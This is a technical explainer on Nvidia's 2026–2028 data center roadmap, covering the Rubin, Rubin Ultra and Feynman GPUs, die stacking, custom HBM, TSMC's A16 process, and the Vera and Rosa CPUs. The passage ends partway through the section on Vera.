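# Nvidia's 2026–2028 data center roadmap: Feynman GPUs, the Rosa CPU, optical NVLink and Groq LPUs

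## What Nvidia announced in March 2026

Nvidia designs most of the processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. On 16 March 2026, at its GTC conference in San Jose, chief executive Jensen Huang presented the data center products Nvidia plans to ship through 2028. The Vera Rubin platform is due in 2026, and Rubin Ultra, a larger version of the same design, is due in 2027. In 2028, Nvidia intends to replace nearly every part at once with a generation called Feynman.

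Nvidia announces its plans this early because its customers have to build around them. At the March 2025 conference, transcribed in Rev's *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*, Huang explained that buyers must line up land, power and capital two or three years before the machines arrive. The roadmap therefore serves both to sell Nvidia's products and to help data center builders plan construction.

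### From die to data center

A chip factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer, then cuts them apart into pieces called dies. The printing equipment can expose only about 858 square millimetres at a time, according to The Next Platform's *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (2026), so a single die cannot be larger than that. Nvidia works around this limit by joining several dies in one package, the finished component that plugs into a board.

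A Rubin package holds two compute dies of roughly the maximum size and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Each stack is 12 dies high and each of those dies stores 3 gigabytes, which gives 288 GB per package. *NVIDIA GTC 2025*, an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), also describes two smaller dies that carry the connections to the outside. Counting each memory stack as one piece, that would make 12 pieces, which matches the number of chips Nvidia gives for one Rubin GPU.

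Two Rubin packages share a board with one Vera CPU, a general-purpose processor that sends them work and runs ordinary software. Two such boards make a compute tray. In a technical blog post, Nvidia describes a rack with 18 of these trays, for a total of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and nine trays of switches that pass data among the GPUs. About 5,000 copper cables run down the back, and the rack weighs about 4,000 pounds. Nvidia sells it as the Vera Rubin NVL72 and calls the rack design Oberon.

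The POD is a block of 40 racks with 1,152 Rubin GPUs. Since an NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, 16 of the racks must be NVL72s. The other 24 hold CPUs, storage, network switches and a separate type of inference chip. A data center is made up of repeated PODs. Nvidia's current product page assumes 40,000 Rubin GPUs in a 100-megawatt site, which is about 556 NVL72 racks, or 2.5 kilowatts per GPU including its share of the site's other equipment. At Hot Chips, a chip-design conference, in August 2026, Nvidia showed figures for a 100-megawatt site on a slide where one would expect figures for a chip. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) took this as a sign that Nvidia now regards the whole data center as its product.

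### What memory and links do when a model runs

A large language model is a long list of numbers called weights. To run it, a processor multiplies the weights by numbers that represent the text. Engineers measure the processor's speed in petaflops. One petaflop is 10^15 floating-point operations (arithmetic on numbers with a fractional part) per second. The speed depends on how precisely the hardware stores each number. The FP4 format uses only four bits per number, which makes the arithmetic faster but less precise.

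Arithmetic speed matters most during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, because it can process all the prompt's tokens (words or fragments of words) together. During decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the processor has to fetch weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, therefore describe prefill as limited by computation and decode as limited by memory.

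A model with a trillion weights at four bits each fills 500 GB, more than one Rubin GPU can hold. If it is split over two GPUs, each must read 250 GB per pass. At 19.2 terabytes per second, the rate Nvidia now gives for Rubin's memory, that takes roughly 13 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 77 tokens per second. With 72 GPUs, each reads about 7 GB, which takes roughly a third of a millisecond. Real 72-GPU systems are slower than this. The calculation also leaves out that one pass can serve many users at once, and that most of the largest models use only part of their weights for any given token.

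The 72 GPUs gain this speed only if they can exchange partial results after every layer of the model. They do this over a scale-up network, which in Nvidia's systems is NVLink. GPUs connected by NVLink form an NVLink domain, which software can treat almost as one large GPU. Mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, depend especially heavily on these links. The sub-networks sit on different GPUs, so tokens have to travel out and back at every mixture-of-experts layer.

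Scale-out networks connect domains to each other over Ethernet or InfiniBand. In training, groups of GPUs work on separate batches of data and then combine their results, which creates a lot of traffic but tolerates more delay than the exchange inside a layer. Nvidia gives each Rubin GPU 3 terabytes per second over NVLink, nearly seven times the 0.45 it provides over the scale-out network. The two networks also cover different distances. Huang's rule in 2025 was to use copper for scale-up as far as it reaches, "call it a meter or two", and optical links for connections across a building (Rev's transcript). Much of the 2028 plan concerns domains that extend beyond those two metres.

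### The roadmap by year and part

Nvidia's slide had a column for each generation, with its parts listed in rows. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) describes the slide year by year, and mashdigi's *NVIDIA unveils more detailed roadmap for the 2028 Feynman generation* adds the networking parts. The rows include an LPU, a DPU and a network card. The LPU is an inference chip from the start-up Groq that keeps model weights in fast on-chip memory. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired most of its staff for $20 billion, according to Patel and colleagues. The DPU, or data processing unit, takes over storage, security and network tasks from the CPU. The network card connects a tray to the scale-out network.

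| Part | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Rubin: 2 compute dies, 50 petaflops FP4, 288 GB HBM4 | Rubin Ultra: 4 compute dies, 100 petaflops FP4, 1 TB HBM4E | Feynman: stacked dies, custom HBM, no figures |
| CPU | Vera | Vera | Rosa |
| LPU | LP30 | LP35, adds the NVFP4 number format | LP40, adds NVLink |
| NVLink generation | 6 | 7 | 8, with co-packaged optics |
| Rack and NVLink domain | Oberon: NVL72 | Oberon: NVL72, or NVL576 across eight racks; Kyber: NVL144 | Kyber: NVL144, or NVL1152 across eight racks |
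| DPU | BlueField-4 | BlueField-4 (no successor named) | BlueField-5 |
| Network card | ConnectX-9 | ConnectX-9 | ConnectX-10 |
| Ethernet switch | Spectrum-6, 102 terabits per second | Spectrum-6 | Spectrum-7, 204 terabits per second |

The 2027 column shows the plan as announced, before reports that Rubin Ultra had been redesigned and the Kyber rack delayed. In March Huang described the Rubin Ultra chip as "taping out", which is when a design team sends its finished design to the factory. The announced package has four compute dies and sixteen memory stacks, twice as many of each as Rubin. Each stack is also taller (16 dies) and each memory die larger (4 GB), so capacity more than triples, from 288 GB to 1,024 GB.

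The new roadmap omits Rubin CPX, a processor for very long prompts that Nvidia unveiled in September 2025. Tom's Hardware concluded that Nvidia now prefers Groq's LPUs. The Next Platform thought it was too early to rule out CPX and could imagine it working alongside the LPUs.

Rubin's headline figure of 50 petaflops is a sparse figure, which assumes that the hardware skips some multiplications by using a format in which two of every four values can drop out. The dense figure, without skipping, is 35 petaflops, and Nvidia uses it for training. The company already gave 50 for inference and 35 for training at the January launch, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES* reported. The B300, the stronger of the preceding Blackwell GPUs, delivers 15 petaflops, so Rubin is 3.3 times as fast by the sparse figure and 2.3 times as fast by the dense one.

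The reliability of the sparse number is disputed. Patel and colleagues wrote of earlier GPUs that nobody achieves Nvidia's sparse ratings in practice. Nvidia responded at Hot Chips that Rubin's scheme is more general than before and that most models can use it without modification. The dispute hardly affects training, for which 35 petaflops is the number to use. Rubin Ultra's 100 petaflops is twice Rubin's 50, so it is probably a sparse figure too, with a dense equivalent of about 70. This is an inference, and in 2025 Patel and colleagues still treated both headline numbers as dense.

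Nvidia has lowered other specifications since the keynote. In March, the specification table in Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years* listed Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes per second and its NVLink bandwidth as 3.6. By late November 2026, Nvidia's product page listed 19.2 and 3, cuts of 13% and 17%, with petaflops and memory capacity unchanged. By the reasoning above, the lower memory bandwidth mainly slows decode, where the processor spends its time waiting for weights. Nvidia already called Rubin "in full production" in March, so its figures for 2027 warrant at least as wide a margin of error.

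### Counting GPUs

The number in a name like NVL72 is the number of GPUs in one NVLink domain, but Nvidia changed its definition of a GPU and later changed it back.

Blackwell, the generation before Rubin, had two compute dies in each package, and Nvidia counted each package as one GPU. At the March 2025 keynote, Huang called that a mistake and said each die would count as a GPU from then on. The first Rubin rack, with 72 packages of two dies each, therefore became the NVL144, and the Rubin Ultra rack, with 144 packages of four dies each, became the NVL576. By the time Vera Rubin launched in January 2026, Nvidia had gone back to counting packages, and the first Rubin rack was called the NVL72 again. The Next Platform judged that Nvidia had been "confusing itself and more than a few customers".

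The reversal would be harmless if the old names had died with the old rule. Two of them live on, attached to different machines:

| Name | Meaning in 2025 | Meaning in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Oberon rack: 72 Rubin packages, 144 dies | One Kyber rack: 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 dies |
| NVL576 | One Kyber rack: 144 Rubin Ultra packages, 576 dies | Eight Oberon racks: 576 Rubin Ultra packages, 2,304 dies |

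So an NVL144 in the 2026 roadmap has four times as many compute dies as an NVL144 in the 2025 roadmap. An article from early 2025 that describes a rack with 576 GPUs is referring to the machine Nvidia now calls NVL144. Going by the names alone, the single-rack domain seems to shrink from 576 to 144, but the planned number of packages hasn't changed.

Below, "GPU" means one package, and the number after "NVL" counts packages. Where dies matter, the text says dies.

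The Vera Rubin POD of 2026 and the NVL1152 of 2028 are easy to confuse because both contain 1,152 GPUs. The POD divides its GPUs into 16 NVLink domains connected by the slower scale-out network, whereas the NVL1152 is meant to connect all of its GPUs in a single domain.

### What Nvidia said about Feynman

Nvidia said very little about the Feynman GPU itself. In the roadmap passage of Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang says only "Feynman has a new GPU, of course" before moving on to the LPU, the CPU and the networking. The slide added that the GPU will use stacked dies and custom HBM. The written summary that Nvidia (2026) published during the conference lists the platform's other parts but gives no specifications for the GPU, including petaflops, memory capacity, power draw or number of dies. Huang did not name a manufacturing process in that passage either.

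Others filled the gap, with varying degrees of certainty. Several sources say that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's GPUs, will or might make Feynman on A16, its 1.6-nanometre process. Peddie (2026), in *Nvidia GTC 2026 keynote*, reports that Huang confirmed this, and also states without qualification that Intel will supply some of the packaging. Mujtaba (2026), in *NVIDIA Feynman GPU Gets 3D Die-Stacking, Custom HBM, & Next-Gen Rosa CPU*, lists A16 in a table with a question mark. Patel and colleagues include A16 among Feynman's main innovations, just after conceding that not much is known about the chip. The Next Platform guesses at 2 nanometres "or smaller". A16 may well turn out to be right, but it is an analysts' inference, and a reader who saw only Peddie's version would think Nvidia had announced it.

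Supply-chain reports are a different sort of evidence because they come from the companies that make boards, cables, memory and racks, usually through analysts who talk to them. Patel and colleagues learned this way about an NVL288, two Kyber racks side by side with copper links between them, which Nvidia did not officially discuss at GTC. Such a report can accurately describe what engineers are working on even if the product never ships.

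Nvidia's own statements are the best evidence of what the company intends, but they are weaker evidence of what it will deliver, as Rubin's memory speed has already shown. For Feynman, almost all the available information is about intentions: a year, a list of parts, and the two phrases on the slide.

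## Feynman GPUs: stacked dies and custom memory

Stacked dies and custom HBM, the only two details on Nvidia's slide about the Feynman GPU, both address a shortage of space. A lithography machine projects a circuit pattern through a mask onto the wafer, and the image is sharp only within a rectangle of about 26 by 33 millimetres. This limits a die to about 858 square millimetres, and Nvidia's largest dies have been close to that limit since 2017. The packages that hold several dies are now running into a size limit too.

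### How large a flat package can get

In a Rubin package, the compute dies and memory stacks sit next to each other on an interposer, a thin layer of dense wiring that carries signals between them. TSMC builds such packages with a process called CoWoS. Engineers measure interposers in reticles. A reticle is the area of a single exposure. TSMC (2026) said in April that it was producing 5.5-reticle packages and planned a 14-reticle version for 2028, with room for about ten large compute dies and 20 HBM stacks. The current version covers about 4,700 square millimetres, and the 2028 version would cover about 12,000, equivalent to a square 11 centimetres on a side.

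Large packages warp as they cool after soldering because the organic board shrinks more than the silicon above it. Silicon expands or contracts by about 3 parts per million per degree, and the board by several times as much. At a point 50 millimetres from the centre, a difference of 10 parts per million per degree and a drop of 200 degrees would shift the two materials a tenth of a millimetre relative to each other, roughly the size of the solder joints between them. The bending also grows with the square of the package's width.

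Rubin Ultra, which Nvidia announced for 2027 with four dies per package, seems to have run into this problem. *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Reportedly Scaled Back to Dual-Die Design* (Zuhair) relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper Ctee that Nvidia has returned to two dies per package and will join two such packages on the circuit board. *曝英伟达4芯片Rubin Ultra“发布仅三个月后就遭取消”引热议* (龙), a Chinese financial news article, cites the firm Global Semi Research's explanation that with four dies in the package, the substrate bent in several directions at once and the dies could not make full contact with it.

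On 30 June, SemiAnalysis posted that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die chip and that its replacement was half the size, with half the performance. The reported reason was concern about manufacturing (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*). Critics replied that the news was three months old and that the number of dies had not changed.

The two accounts differ mainly in what they count. If the reports are right, each package loses half its dies, so a rack keeps its performance only if it holds twice as many packages. Zuhair expects no loss, but puts four dies on each blade of the Kyber rack. Mujtaba, in *NVIDIA Rubin & Rubin Ultra Platforms Facing Design/Spec Issues As Per Rumors*, also expects no loss, but puts four two-die packages on each blade. Patel and colleagues counted 36 blades per rack, so these descriptions give 144 and 288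 dies, compared with 576 in the rack Nvidia announced. Unless Nvidia also fits more packages into the rack, SemiAnalysis's account fits these numbers better.

Reports also suggest a cut in Rubin Ultra's memory. Mujtaba reports a rumour that yield problems at the memory makers Micron and SK Hynix have reduced the stacks from 16 dies to 12, for a total of 768 GB. He calculates that this is 2.66 times the 288 GB in a Rubin package, but the 768 GB would now be split across two packages, so each would have only 1.33 times as much as Rubin. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a further cut to eight dies. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* mentions test designs with as little as 192 GB, some of them with the older HBM4. Eight stacks of eight 3 GB dies hold 192 GB, which suggests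 that the 192 GB design uses the same memory dies as Rubin in shorter stacks.

| Package | Compute dies | FP4 petaflops (sparse) | HBM stacks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin | 2 | 50 | 8, each 12 high | 288 GB |
| Rubin Ultra as announced | 4 | 100 | 16, each 16 high | 1,024 GB |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra, 16-high stacks | 2 | about 50 | 8 | 512 GB |
| Two-die Rubin Ultra, 12-high stacks | 2 | about 50 | 8 | 384 GB |
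| Two-die Rubin Ultra, 8-high stacks | 2 | about 50 | 8 | 256 GB |

The last three rows are estimates that combine the reports with the announced 4 GB memory dies. In the bottom row, Rubin Ultra has less memory than its predecessor, Rubin. Its advantage would then be bandwidth, because a stack's speed depends on its interface, not its number of dies.

Nvidia did not comment on SemiAnalysis's post. Two weeks later the company said "our roadmap is intact" (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*). That statement leaves open whether anything inside the package has changed.

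TSMC is developing CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer used in packaging with a rectangular panel. Four squares, each with the area of 14 reticles, do not fit two by two on a standard 300-millimetre wafer because they need a circle 310 millimetres across. A panel of 515 by 510 millimetres, one of the sizes 龙 lists, has room for 16. 龙 puts volume production between late 2028 and mid-2029. Zafar (2026), in *NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier*, reports that the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo expects CoPoS in 2028, with a glass layer in place of the interposer, and connects it with Feynman. On 龙's schedule, CoPoS would miss most or all of Feynman's launch year.

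### How to build a stack

Stacking adds silicon without widening the package. The factory first makes the vertical connections, called through-silicon vias, by etching narrow holes into a wafer, filling them with copper, and grinding the back of the wafer until the copper shows. Grinding thins the wafer from about three quarters of a millimetre to a few hundredths of a millimetre.

The next step is bonding, which HBM stacks have so far done with tiny solder bumps. Hybrid bonding uses no solder. The factory polishes two surfaces extremely flat, each with copper pads recessed slightly below the surrounding glass-like oxide, and presses them together. The oxide sticks at once, and heating then expands the copper until the pads meet and fuse. AMD's V-Cache processors, which carry an extra layer of cache memory, have pads 9 micrometres apart, against about 36 for the solder bumps AMD compared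 them with. This allows about 12,000 connections per square millimetre instead of 770. Signals also travel only a few hundredths of a millimetre to the next layer, instead of centimetres across the package.

TSMC sells this technology as SoIC. 凤凰网's *消息称英伟达下一代 GPU“Feynman”使用台积电A16制程* (2026), which relays a report by the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes, describes two versions. In the chip-on-wafer version, the factory tests individual dies and bonds only the good ones. In the wafer-on-wafer version, it bonds two whole wafers and then cuts them. This is quicker and makes alignment easier, but it pairs some good dies with bad ones. If 70% of the dies on each wafer work, only 49% of the pairs do. GPU makers can reduce this loss by switching off faulty parts of a die, but chip-on-wafer looks safer for dies near the exposure limit.

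A GPU that draws 2,000 watts at 0.75 volts needs about 2,700 amperes, and in a stack, the upper die's share must pass through the lower one. Each via for that current takes up space the lower die could have used for transistors. But stacking can also improve power delivery. In 2022 the British company Graphcore bonded its Bow processor to a second wafer full of capacitors, which store charge close to the transistors and steady the voltage. Graphcore reported up to 40% more performance and 16% more performance per watt from this change.

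Removing heat is harder because the cooler sits on top of the package, so the lower die's heat has to pass through the upper die. Mujtaba lists rumoured Rubin platforms of 1,800 and 2,300 watts. If the two compute dies produced all 2,300 watts, they would give off 1.3 watts per square millimetre. The actual figure would be lower because memory uses some of the power, but a second layer using the same power on the same area would double it.

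Slower clocks make up for much of this. The power a circuit uses for switching rises with its frequency and with the square of its voltage. If a designer can lower both by 20%, power falls to 0.8³, about half. Two stacked dies would then produce about as much heat as one die at full speed and do 1.6 times the work. The real gain would be smaller, because transistors also leak current when idle and stop working properly below a certain voltage. Even so, stacking compute dies can be worthwhile without a breakthrough in cooling, though it takes twice the silicon to get less than twice the speed.

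### Cache or compute in the second layer

Nvidia did not specify on the slide what it will stack. heise online's *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* interprets the slide as meaning several stacked GPU dies and says Huang confirmed this. Huang mentions only a new GPU in the roadmap passage, so stacked GPU dies are better treated as one reading of the slide. The Next Platform also considers a stacked layer of SRAM, the fast memory processors use as cache, or a combination of SRAM and GPU dies.

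SRAM is the easier choice for stacking because it gives off little heat. AMD has sold processors with stacked SRAM since 2022. The Ryzen 7 5800X3D has a 64-megabyte SRAM die on top of its processor die, which triples its largest cache from 32 to 96 megabytes. AMD had to lower the maximum clock to 4.5 gigahertz, from 4.7 in the ordinary version. In the 9800X3D, released in 2024, AMD moved the cache underneath, which put the processor die next to the cooler, and raised the maximum clock to 5.2 gigahertz from its predecessor's 5.0. Moving SRAM to a separate die also frees space for arithmetic units on the more expensive processor die. Newer manufacturing processes shrink SRAM very little, so the cache can be made with an older, cheaper process.

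The drawback of SRAM is that it takes up a lot of area. AMD's 64 MB took up about 41 square millimetres. At that density, the largest die that can be made in a single exposure would hold about 1.3 GB, less than half a percent of Rubin's HBM capacity. Even 72 packages with two such layers each would hold 193 GB, while a trillion-weight model in 4-bit numbers needs 500 GB. Stacked SRAM could keep frequently used data close to the arithmetic units, so they access HBM less often, but most of the weights would stay in HBM.

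heise online writes that chip makers have so far stacked mainly cache on a large scale. AMD's AI accelerators go somewhat further. The MI355X of 2025 has eight compute dies bonded on top of two base dies that hold 256 megabytes of cache and the connections to memory and other chips. It draws 1,400 watts. The hot layer sits next to the cooler and the cooler-running layer below it, as in the 9800X3D.

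Stacking compute dies on top of each other would give more arithmetic per package, but nobody sells such a stack at anything close to this power. According to heise online, manufacturers have not yet solved the problem of heat in the lower dies for mass production. The closest published figures are for memory stacked on a GPU. In December 2025 imec, a Belgian research institute, presented simulations of four HBM stacks placed directly on top of a GPU. Peak temperature reached about 140 °C, against about 69 °C for the usual side-by-side layout. A series of changes brought it down to about 71 °C, but one of them, halving the GPU's clock, made training steps 28% slower. Two layers of compute would be a different case and probably a harder one, since both would generate a lot of heat.

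TSMC's published schedule doesn't settle the question either. In April the company promised stacks of two dies made on A14, its 1.4-nanometre process, for 2029. These are meant to have 1.8 times as many connections per area as stacks of two dies made on N2, its 2-nanometre process. The A14 stacks will come too late for Feynman, but the N2 stacks show that TSMC at least has a technology for bonding advanced logic to advanced logic. For 2028, a compute die on top of a base of SRAM and communication circuits still looks more likely, because AMD has already shown that this design works in a large accelerator.

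### Custom HBM

Every HBM stack has a base die at the bottom, under the DRAM dies that store the data. The base die passes data between the DRAM and the GPU and contains the circuits for testing and repairing the stack. In HBM4, each stack's connection to the GPU has 2,048 data lines. Multiplying the number of lines by the speed of each line in bits per second and dividing by eight gives the stack's bandwidth in bytes per second. Rubin's original bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second over eight stacks required 10.7 gigabits per second on each line, and the revised 19.2 terabytes per second requires 9.4.

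The base die may have caused that revision. Mujtaba relays a rumour that poor base dies from Micron and SK Hynix kept Nvidia from getting fast enough memory for Rubin, and the later change in the specifications fits this account. Nexithon Technologies' *Nvidia's Rubin ships 13% less memory bandwidth than the launch deck promised* (2026) found that Nvidia made the change without announcing it and that the eight-GPU version of the system lost even more, 26% of its memory bandwidth.

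With custom HBM, the buyer designs some of the logic in the base die. According to heise online, memory makers build base dies on processes meant for DRAM, which are poor at fast logic. A company such as TSMC can make the same circuits smaller and more efficient. SK Hynix already has TSMC make the base dies for its standard HBM4, but custom HBM also lets the buyer change the design.

Nvidia could use that freedom in two opposite ways. In the version heise online describes, the control logic moves from the base die into the GPU. Other designs move circuits from the GPU into the base die, which leaves more of the GPU's area for arithmetic. Marvell, a chip designer that offers custom HBM, promised in December 2024 up to 25% more area for compute, 33% more memory and 70% less power for the memory interface, though these are a supplier's best-case figures. Nvidia has not said which approach it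 prefers. Custom HBM would also make it harder to switch suppliers, because each memory maker would have to adapt to Nvidia's own logic, while standard HBM from one supplier can replace another's with limited changes.

Custom logic does not by itself make the stack hold more. Capacity still depends on the number of stacks, the dies in each and the gigabytes per die. Tom's Hardware expects Feynman to use a custom variant of HBM4E, the memory planned for Rubin Ultra, and to exceed 1 TB per package. SK Hynix is already supplying samples of HBM4E with 48 GB per stack and 16 gigabits per second per line, Wccftech reports. At that speed a stack with 2,048 lines delivers 4.1 terabytes per second. The following estimates for Feynman assume such stacks, with either 12 or 16 dies of 4 GB each:

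| HBM stacks per Feynman package (assumed) | Estimated capacity | Estimated bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| 8, as in Rubin | 384–512 GB | 33 TB/s |
| 16, as announced for Rubin Ultra | 768–1,024 GB | 66 TB/s |
| 20, the most TSMC plans for in 2028 | 960–1,280 GB | 82 TB/s |

Only the largest package gets clearly past 1 TB, so Tom's Hardware's expectation requires either a very big package or denser memory than today's samples. The bandwidth column is optimistic because it assumes the full speed of those samples. The Next Platform says the original Rubin Ultra gets 32 terabytes per second from 16 stacks that could in theory reach 64, perhaps because Nvidia wanted to limit power and heat. heise online also points out that Nvidia's slide shows Feynman as noticeably smaller than Rubin and Rubin Ultra, which is weak evidence for the first row over the last.

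### TSMC's A16 process

According to most reports, TSMC will probably make Feynman's compute dies on A16. In August, 凤凰网 repeated DigiTimes's claim, attributed to industry sources, that Feynman would combine A16 with more SoIC stacking. TSMC describes A16 as a process for high-performance chips with complex signal routes and dense power delivery. That suits a large GPU, but TSMC does not name Nvidia as the customer for such a chip.

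A16's main novelty is that its power wires run on the back of the wafer, which leaves the front to the signal wires. On an ordinary chip, both share the layers above the transistors and compete for space. Intel's similar technology, PowerVia, connects the power to each transistor's contact. TSMC's version, Super Power Rail, connects it directly to the source and drain, the two ends of the path that current takes through a transistor. AnandTech's *TSMC's 1.6nm Technology Announced for Late 2026* reports TSMC's view that this saves the most area, and adds that it is also the most complex and expensive approach to produce.

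Compared with N2P, the improved version of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, A16 is 8–10% faster at the same voltage or uses 15–20% less power at the same speed, and fits up to 10% more circuitry into the same area, according to PhoneArena's *TSMC's A16 process node will be ready for mass production* (2026). Feynman's gains over Rubin would be larger than these because Rubin uses an older 3-nanometre process. But a second busy compute layer would add far more heat than a 20% power saving would remove.

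Backside power also makes cooling harder. To reach the transistors from behind, the factory has to grind away almost all the silicon there, which normally helps spread heat away from hot spots. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC 1.6nm update* notes that the technology creates new problems as well as solving some, and requires extra design work. A stacked A16 chip would have this cooling problem in addition to the difficulty of cooling the buried lower die.

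TSMC's schedule for A16 fits Nvidia's schedule for Feynman. Wallstreetcn's *Tailored for AI High-Performance Computing* (2026) cites industry sources who say TSMC has finished verifying A16 and will start mass production in the last quarter of 2026. PhoneArena expects the first products in 2027 or 2028.

### Will Feynman have at least eight dies?

The Next Platform infers that Feynman will have at least eight GPU dies per package. It expects a process of 2 nanometres or smaller and assumes that this requires High-NA lithography, a newer technique that prints details of about 8 nanometres instead of 13. High-NA optics shrink the mask's pattern twice as much in one direction, so a single exposure covers only half the height and the maximum die area falls from 858 to 429 square millimetres. Nvidia would then need eight dies to match the silicon area of the original four-die Rubin Ultra.

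The calculation is correct, but TSMC contradicts the assumption about High-NA. Kevin Zhang, a senior TSMC executive, said the company would adopt High-NA machines only when they bring a "meaningful, measurable benefit". *TSMC reiterates it doesn't need High-NA EUV for 1.4nm-class process technology* (Tom's Hardware) reports that TSMC will not use them for A16 or A14, and probably won't use them in mass production until at least 2030. A16 is essentially N2P with backside power, and N2P does not need High-NA either. So if TSMC makes Feynman on A16, each die can still be up to 858 square millimetres.

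The comparison with Rubin Ultra has weakened too. If that GPU now has two dies per package, Feynman would need only four half-size dies to match its area. Feynman may still have eight dies, for instance as four stacks of two, but the lithography is no reason to expect it.

Intel plans to use High-NA machines for its 14A process, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it doesn't need High-NA EUV chipmaking tools*. If Intel made some of the dies, the machines' smaller exposure area would apply to those dies but not to any that TSMC made.

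### Intel's possible role

According to reports, Intel might package Feynman's finished dies and might also manufacture some of them. For packaging, Intel offers EMIB, which connects neighbouring dies through small silicon bridges inside the substrate, so no large interposer is needed. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges. *Intel EMIB-T Breaks Past Existing AI & HPC Scaling Limits* (Mujtaba, 2026) describes Intel's plans for packages with more than ten reticles of silicon, so the technology is aimed at the sizes where CoWoS has had trouble.

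The evidence that Nvidia will use Intel Foundry is poor. *Intel Foundry Snags AMD, NVIDIA, and OpenAI as Design Wins* (Mujtaba, 2026) included Nvidia among the reported customers for Intel's 18A and 14A processes. A week later, *Intel Foundry Securing Packaging & Wafer Deal With NVIDIA* (Mujtaba, 2026) presented a deal for both packaging and wafers as moving forward. That article's main source is an anonymous X account, which wrote that Nvidia was the customer behind Intel's new investments and called its own source "bulletproof".

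Intel itself has said much less. The article quotes chief executive Lip-Bu Tan as calling the higher spending a sign of confidence in customers and mentioning long-term agreements and EMIB-T, but he declined to name any customer. Nvidia and Intel have a public partnership under which Intel builds server processors with NVLink and PC chips with Nvidia graphics. Those are Intel's own processors, so the partnership is not evidence that Intel will make Nvidia's GPUs.

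Other companies have gone further in public. In November, Microsoft announced that it would use EMIB-T for its Azure chips, as TechPowerUp reported in *Microsoft to Use Intel's EMIB Advanced Packaging Technology*. Google has reportedly chosen it over CoWoS for a coming AI chip, according to Shilov (2026), in *Intel's EMIB packaging gains traction*. That makes a packaging order from Nvidia plausible, especially as a second source alongside TSMC. Having Intel manufacture compute dies would be a much bigger step, because Nvidia's engineers would have to redo the circuit layout of an A16 design for Intel's 18A or 14A transistors and test a second version of the chip.

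## The Rosa CPU

Nvidia will pair Feynman GPUs with a new CPU called Rosa, which first appeared on its roadmap in March 2026. Sources disagree about whom the chip is named after. Nvidia's blog names the chemist Rosalind Franklin, The Next Platform names the medical physicist Rosalyn Yalow, and Tom's Hardware quotes Huang calling it "short for Rosalyn". Nvidia has disclosed little about Rosa, so the best guide to it is Vera, the CPU it will replace.

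### What CPUs do beside GPUs

A GPU applies the same arithmetic to many numbers at once, which suits a language model. It runs ordinary software poorly, because that software is full of decisions and steps that depend on earlier steps. The CPU does that work, which includes loading and preparing data, splitting text into tokens and assigning requests to GPUs.

AI agents add to this work. An agent is a model that carries out a task by using software tools in a loop. In an example from Nvidia, the model writes a command to compile and run a small program, the CPU executes it, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step. The command runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that keeps faulty code from damaging anything outside it.

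CPUs also score answers in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt many tasks and strengthening the behavior that earns high scores. For programming tasks, scoring usually means running the model's code against a set of tests.

Slow CPU steps can leave GPUs idle. Suppose an agent's model generates text for 3 seconds, then waits 2 seconds for a tool to run on the CPU. If the GPUs serve only this agent, they are idle 40% of the time. A CPU core twice as fast would cut the wait to 1 second and the idle share to 25%. Adding more cores of the same speed wouldn't shorten the wait, because the agent can't start its next step until it has the result of the last one.

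Operators fill such gaps by running many agents at once. If the GPUs can generate text for 300 agents at a time, taking 3 seconds for each, the agents make 100 tool calls per second. Each call occupies a CPU core for 2 seconds, so keeping up takes 200 cores. With only 150 cores, 75 calls finish per second and the GPUs are idle a quarter of the time, so adding cores helps as much as making them faster.

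Core speed still matters when there are enough cores. In the example, 200 agents are waiting for a tool at any moment, and each one's KV cache takes up memory while it waits. Some reinforcement learning systems also wait for every score before they update the model's weights. If the GPUs work for eight minutes and then wait two minutes for the slowest test, they are idle 20% of the time. Doubling the core's speed reduces that to 11%.

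### Vera, the starting point

Vera has 88 Olympus cores. Nvidia designed these itself, whereas its previous server CPU, Grace, used Neoverse V2 cores designed by Arm, as ServeTheHome notes. Both CPUs use Arm's instruction set, the list of commands that software can give the processor. AMD's and Intel's server CPUs use x86 instead.

The Olympus core can decode ten instructions per clock cycle. To keep it supplied with instructions, it has to predict which path a program will take at each branch, because waiting to find out would leave it idle. It also predicts the results of some slow operations so that later instructions can proceed. Nvidia says Olympus completes up to 50% more instructions per cycle than Grace's cores.

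Each core runs two threads, or streams of instructions, for a total of 176. Nvidia says Vera divides each core's resources between its two threads instead of making them compete, as ordinary designs do, so a busy thread slows the other less. Cozma and Lam (2026), in *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose*, object that Nvidia's diagram wrongly shows the threads in x86 processors taking turns at every stage. Those processors' cores can already execute instructions from both threads in the same cycle.

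Vera's memory supplies 1.2 terabytes per second, or about 14 gigabytes per second per core. All 88 cores are on one die and share 164 megabytes of cache. AMD divides its server processors into several smaller dies, which makes it cheaper to add cores but slows data that crosses between dies.

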